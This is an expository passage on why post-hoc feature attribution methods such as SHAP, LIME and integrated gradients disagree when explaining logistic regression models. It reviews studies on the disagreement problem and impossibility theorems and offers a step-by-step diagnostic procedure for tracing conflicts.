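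In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for example, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes had almost the same average AUROC on medical questions, 0.721 and 0.724. But on one altered style of writing, the difference of means was better in all four language models, by 0.07 on average. Suppression could produce this result, because subtracting a noise input helps only while its noise matches the noise in the other input. If input 2 in the earlier example started to measure unrelated noise, the logistic regression score would be z plus two separate noises, and its correlation with z would fall from 1 to 0.58. The difference of means gives input 2 no weight, so its correlation would stay at 0.71.

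A pattern still only describes an association. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, about real and invented places, people and events. A logistic regression on the activations separated the two perfectly. The difference of means did too, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The difference of means had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with a direction that makes the model refuse, about what two random directions would have. Its similarity with another direction that also separated real from invented was only 0.11, so different directions can detect the same thing.

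A single direction both detected and switched off another behaviour, which was wrapping the model's output in formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detecting and a steering direction did not predict which behaviours they could steer. To find out, they had to add the direction and observe what the model did.

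## What agreement and disagreement show about an explanation

Two correct rankings of the inputs to the same logistic regression can differ because they use different output scales, baselines, global summaries or treatments of correlated inputs. Some researchers take such differences as evidence that post-hoc methods are unreliable, while others see them as a sign that the methods measure different things.

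### The study that named the disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" in February 2022. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two methods disagreed if they gave different top inputs (21 people), opposite signs (19), a different order for the top inputs (18) or a different order for two inputs of interest, such as salary and credit score (16).

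The study turned these criteria into six measures, including feature agreement, sign agreement and Spearman's correlation. Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same position on both top-k lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of inputs that both methods order the same way. In the earlier table of four inputs, where B and C trade places, rank agreement for k = 3 is 1/3 and pairwise rank agreement is 5/6.

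Krishna and colleagues applied six post-hoc methods to several kinds of model, including logistic regressions on COMPAS and on a German credit dataset. The methods disagreed about as much on the logistic regressions as on neural networks, or less. The researchers suggested that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods give explanations that are wrong in different ways.

But one of their results has a simpler cause. On both kinds of model, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed with either method in the other. For a logistic regression, this split follows from algebra alone, because the gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes and the other two methods return contributions. Sampling noise probably didn't cause it, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the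 scores stopped changing.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Their reasons for preferring one explanation included the method's theory or publication date (33%), their own intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One respondent said the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour close to the case, which the algebra supports. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (the reported 86%) relied on arbitrary rules or had no way to resolve them.

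These results describe the field as of early 2022. Han and colleagues explained the split between slopes and contributions later that year. Researchers have since proved limits on what attributions can show and tried to reduce the disagreement.

### Unreliable methods or different questions

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin called for readable models to replace post-hoc explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, quote her complaint that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Disagreement between rankings is not enough to show that one of them is wrong, though it can seem to support her complaint. Logistic regression is a readable model, and its post-hoc rankings conflict even when each is calculated exactly.

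A better reason to follow Rudin's advice is that, with a logistic regression, an analyst can calculate what each method ought to return and trace a conflict to its cause, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The loss in accuracy, if any, varies. In Krishna and colleagues' study, logistic regression matched the neural network on COMPAS (both were 84% accurate) and beat it on the credit data (74% against 70%). Neural networks were more accurate on the three datasets in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023).

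The view that the methods answer different questions has two main versions. Han and colleagues argue that the methods differ in how they alter the case. Herbinger and colleagues use a framework based on removing inputs, in which each method requires choices about how to fill in the removed inputs, which aspect of the model to measure and how to credit interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes little sense, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends using disagreement to learn about the model.

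For logistic regression, this view explains most of the conflicts, since each follows from a choice that an analyst can name. But a score can still be wrong once the question is fixed. For example, LIME's score of zero for the age of a 45-year-old depends on the number of bins, and it is not the answer to any question a reader would knowingly ask.

Readable models can also be hard to understand. Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a standard reference for this doubt, calls interpretability a slippery concept. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 32,768 features of a language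 model's activations, and the lasso penalty left about 1,400 nonzero weights, which is too many to keep in mind even though each one is readable. Even the four-input example has several defensible rankings, so access to the coefficients doesn't settle which inputs matter most.

### Impossibility theorems and linear models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only an input's attribution can tell how the model behaves near a case, for example whether raising the input raises the output. They consider methods whose scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline average, and which score each input separately when the model is a sum of one-input functions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any test based on such scores, they prove that if the class of possible models is flexible enough,

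specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. Both quantities refer to the worst case. If a test detects a rising output with a probability of at least 90% for every model, then for some models with a falling output it gives a false alarm at least 90% of the time.

The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline as well as near the case. However a flexible model behaves near the case, its outputs farther away can differ in ways that give the attribution any chosen value.

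A logistic regression cannot bend like this, because its slope on the log-odds scale is the same everywhere. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly. But the reader still needs the baseline to work out the slope from a contribution. In the four-input example, a 44-year-old has a Shapley value of −0.04 for age, even though the model's predicted risk rises with age.

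Adding a squared term brings back part of the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. With n = 2, the log-odds of a logistic regression take this form when the model includes both an input and its square, as the thyroid model did with age. If a is 1, and x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75 over the baseline data, the log-odds are 0 at x = 1 and average 0.75 over the baseline, so the input's contribution is −0.75. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising the input raises the log-odds.

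They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments, including those on whether raising an input would raise the output. Part of this result could have occurred with a linear model too. Their test infers the direction from the score, and with a baseline at the mean, β(x − μ) has the same sign as β only for cases above the mean, which is half of them if the input is symmetric. With the baseline r at each input's minimum, x − r is never negative, so the score never has the wrong sign. This fits their finding that integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum as the baseline than with the mean. The experiments therefore reflect both the effect in the theorem and the simpler difference between slopes and contributions.

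Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Two evaluations are enough to find the direction of an input's effect in a logistic regression, one with the input as it is and one with it raised.

### Training for agreement and splitting the data

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to remove disagreement by changing the model. They trained neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven inputs each, using a loss that also penalises low correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods on unseen data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and still beat logistic regression.

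Adding random inputs tested whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless. LIME ranked these inputs among its top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% of the time after consensus training. This test would detect scores that had become random, but not methods that agreed on the wrong order of the useful inputs.

Consensus training also made the networks more linear. Weight decay, a ridge-like penalty on a network's weights, seemed to do so too but barely raised agreement, so the researchers concluded that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement. They measured linearity by the mean absolute error of a linear fit to the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. Weight decay tends to shrink those outputs, which would lower the error even if the network's function stayed just as curved. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against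 a link between linearity and agreement. Consensus training produces a new model, so a bank could not use it to explain a decision its existing model has already made.

Herbinger and colleagues leave the model unchanged and divide the data into regions where the methods agree. One of their examples is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that reveals x₁ before the other inputs gives x₁ a score of zero, and a method that reveals it last gives it 3x₁x₂. The Shapley value is half of that. In the region where x₂ = 1, all three scores are 3x₁.

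Their method, *GRANITE*, finds such regions with a decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the difference between two explanations. They tested it on hourly bike rentals with three kinds of model. With three levels of splits, which allow up to eight regions, 2% to 6% of the original disagreement remained in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, between marginal and conditional effects on individual predictions, 11% to 16% remained. They note that smooth interactions may need many regions, which makes the result harder to read.

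A logistic regression without product terms has no interactions on the log-odds scale for *GRANITE* to remove, though the method could still separate groups within which correlated inputs vary independently. It does not address disagreements that come from the choice of units, scale or global summary. Splitting the data also hides the importance of the input used for the split. In a region that contains only working days, "working day" has the same value in every row and scores zero, even though it was used for the split because it matters.

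### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods is evidence only if they could have disagreed. For the log-odds of a logistic regression, marginal SHAP and integrated gradients with the same mean baseline are algebraically equal. They agree even on a suppressor, which can help the model without being related to the outcome, so their agreement is not evidence that an input is related to it. Agreement is more informative when the two calculations differ in one choice. If marginal and conditional SHAP values give the same ranking, correlation between inputs does not affect their order for this model and dataset. If attributions for the probability and the log-odds give the same ranking, the logistic curve does not affect the order either.

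Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether agreement between attribution methods predicts the effects of an intervention. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on features inside the language model GPT-2 Small to detect positive film reviews. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave identical attributions on the logistic regression. On the neural network, their rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. They then raised each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". For both classifiers, the sizes of the attributions correlated with the sizes of these shifts at only 0.20 to 0.28.

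They conclude that agreement between methods does not show that the scores accurately reflect causes. The result is sound for GPT-2, but it is not evidence that SHAP explained the classifiers incorrectly, because the intervention changed GPT-2, while SHAP explained separate classifiers trained on GPT-2's features. The three methods' exact agreement on the logistic regression could not have revealed this difference.

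The signs of the effects fit the distinction between slopes and contributions. The correlation with the direction of the shifts was 0.41 for the logistic regression's weights and −0.05 for the SHAP values. Predicting the effect of raising a feature by a set amount requires a slope, and signed contributions average about zero over a dataset.

Agreement across retrained models is evidence of stability. Caraker and colleagues report that when SHAP values are averaged over at least 25 models, pairs of inputs change order less than 1% of the time. But the averaged ranking may differ from an individual model's ranking.

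### A diagnostic procedure

When a ranking from a post-hoc method conflicts with the coefficients of a logistic regression, an analyst can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Same model.** Compute both rankings from one fitted model with the same coding of the inputs. In Thackshanaramana's study, at least one of the top three inputs differed in 76.8% of pairs of models that predicted the same label, and for a tree-based model paired with a logistic regression the figure was 87.6%. If the conflict remains on a single model, the cause is in the methods or their settings.

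2. **Same output scale.** Explain the log-odds with both methods. If the conflict disappears, it came from the logistic curve, and the reader has to decide which scale matters. If it remains, the curve cannot be the whole cause.

3. **Same baseline.** Compare each person's contributions with βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) instead of βᵢ, the mismatch that lowered SHAP's marks in OpenXAI. A plot of an input's SHAP values against the input's own values makes this easy. Without product terms, the points should form a straight line with slope βᵢ that crosses zero at the baseline. A line with the right slope that crosses elsewhere means a different baseline. Scattered points suggest sampling noise, conditional values or the wrong scale. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on radar images of floods, notes that a single method can also disagree with itself when its baseline or other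 settings change.

4. **Same global summary.** In the four-input example, Spearman's correlation between the raw coefficients and mean absolute SHAP is −0.8. Standardising the coefficients raises it to 0.8, and replacing the mean absolute value with the root mean square raises it to 1. A conflict that remains may come from using different rows for the two summaries, or from a score that measures error, such as permutation importance.

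5. **Enough samples.** Repeat the calculation with another random seed. If two runs of one method differ as much as the two methods do, noise could explain the conflict. If the runs agree with each other but not with the formula, the cause is systematic. LIME's bins are an example, and more copies will not remove their effect.

6. **Correlation.** Check whether the method uses conditional values. Marginal values on the log-odds should match the coefficient formula at any correlation, so if they still do not match after the other steps, the likely cause is an error, such as a forgotten product term or scores attached to the wrong columns. Even a perfect match doesn't make the coefficients stable, so the analyst should also refit the model on resampled data.

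Correlation between inputs is a poor first explanation for a disagreement between coefficients and attributions, because it is present in most real datasets and the effect of a difference in units or baseline can be mistaken for it.

### From a linear model to a neural network

If an attribution method matches the formula on a logistic regression, its code reads the right columns, uses the intended scale and baseline, and gets the signs right. This check is worth running before applying the same code to a neural network. It does not test how the method handles interactions, curved effects or rows with impossible combinations of values, because none of these affect the marginal scores of a linear model on the log-odds scale.

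The stability of a linear model's ranking also does not carry over to a neural network. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the neural network's top five inputs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.38 between training runs, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the two tree-based models.

Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can become uninformative when a model departs only slightly from linearity. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other data points that the prediction alone would allow. For a linear function, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function, so the gradient is informative. For differentiable functions that stay within a small distance ε of a linear one, the gradient is completely uninformative. For instance, adding 0.001 × sin(1000 × age) to the example's log-odds changes them by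 at most 0.001 but can change the gradient with respect to age by as much as 1, which is 25 times the coefficient for age.

Other methods are less sensitive to such ripples. If a model's log-odds stay within ε of a weighted sum on all rows, real and artificial, every average in the Shapley calculation is within ε of its linear value. Each marginal Shapley value is then within 2ε of β(x − μ), or 0.002 in this case. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noise with standard deviation σ, is within about 0.8ε/σ of the slope. A method that works on a linear model can therefore also work on a nearly linear network, but only if it averages over enough of the input space and the analyst can show that ε is small.

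For more flexible models, averaging is not enough. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep tree's value at one age does not constrain its value at the next. The same holds for sums of such trees that each use one input, even though SHAP then recovers each input's contribution exactly. Limiting the depth of a single tree makes its SHAP values informative again. Their standard is strict, since an informative explanation must rule out behaviour with certainty, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data. A patient who wants to know what a network would predict at a lower blood pressure needs the network's prediction for that blood pressure, however well an attribution method scored on a logistic regression.
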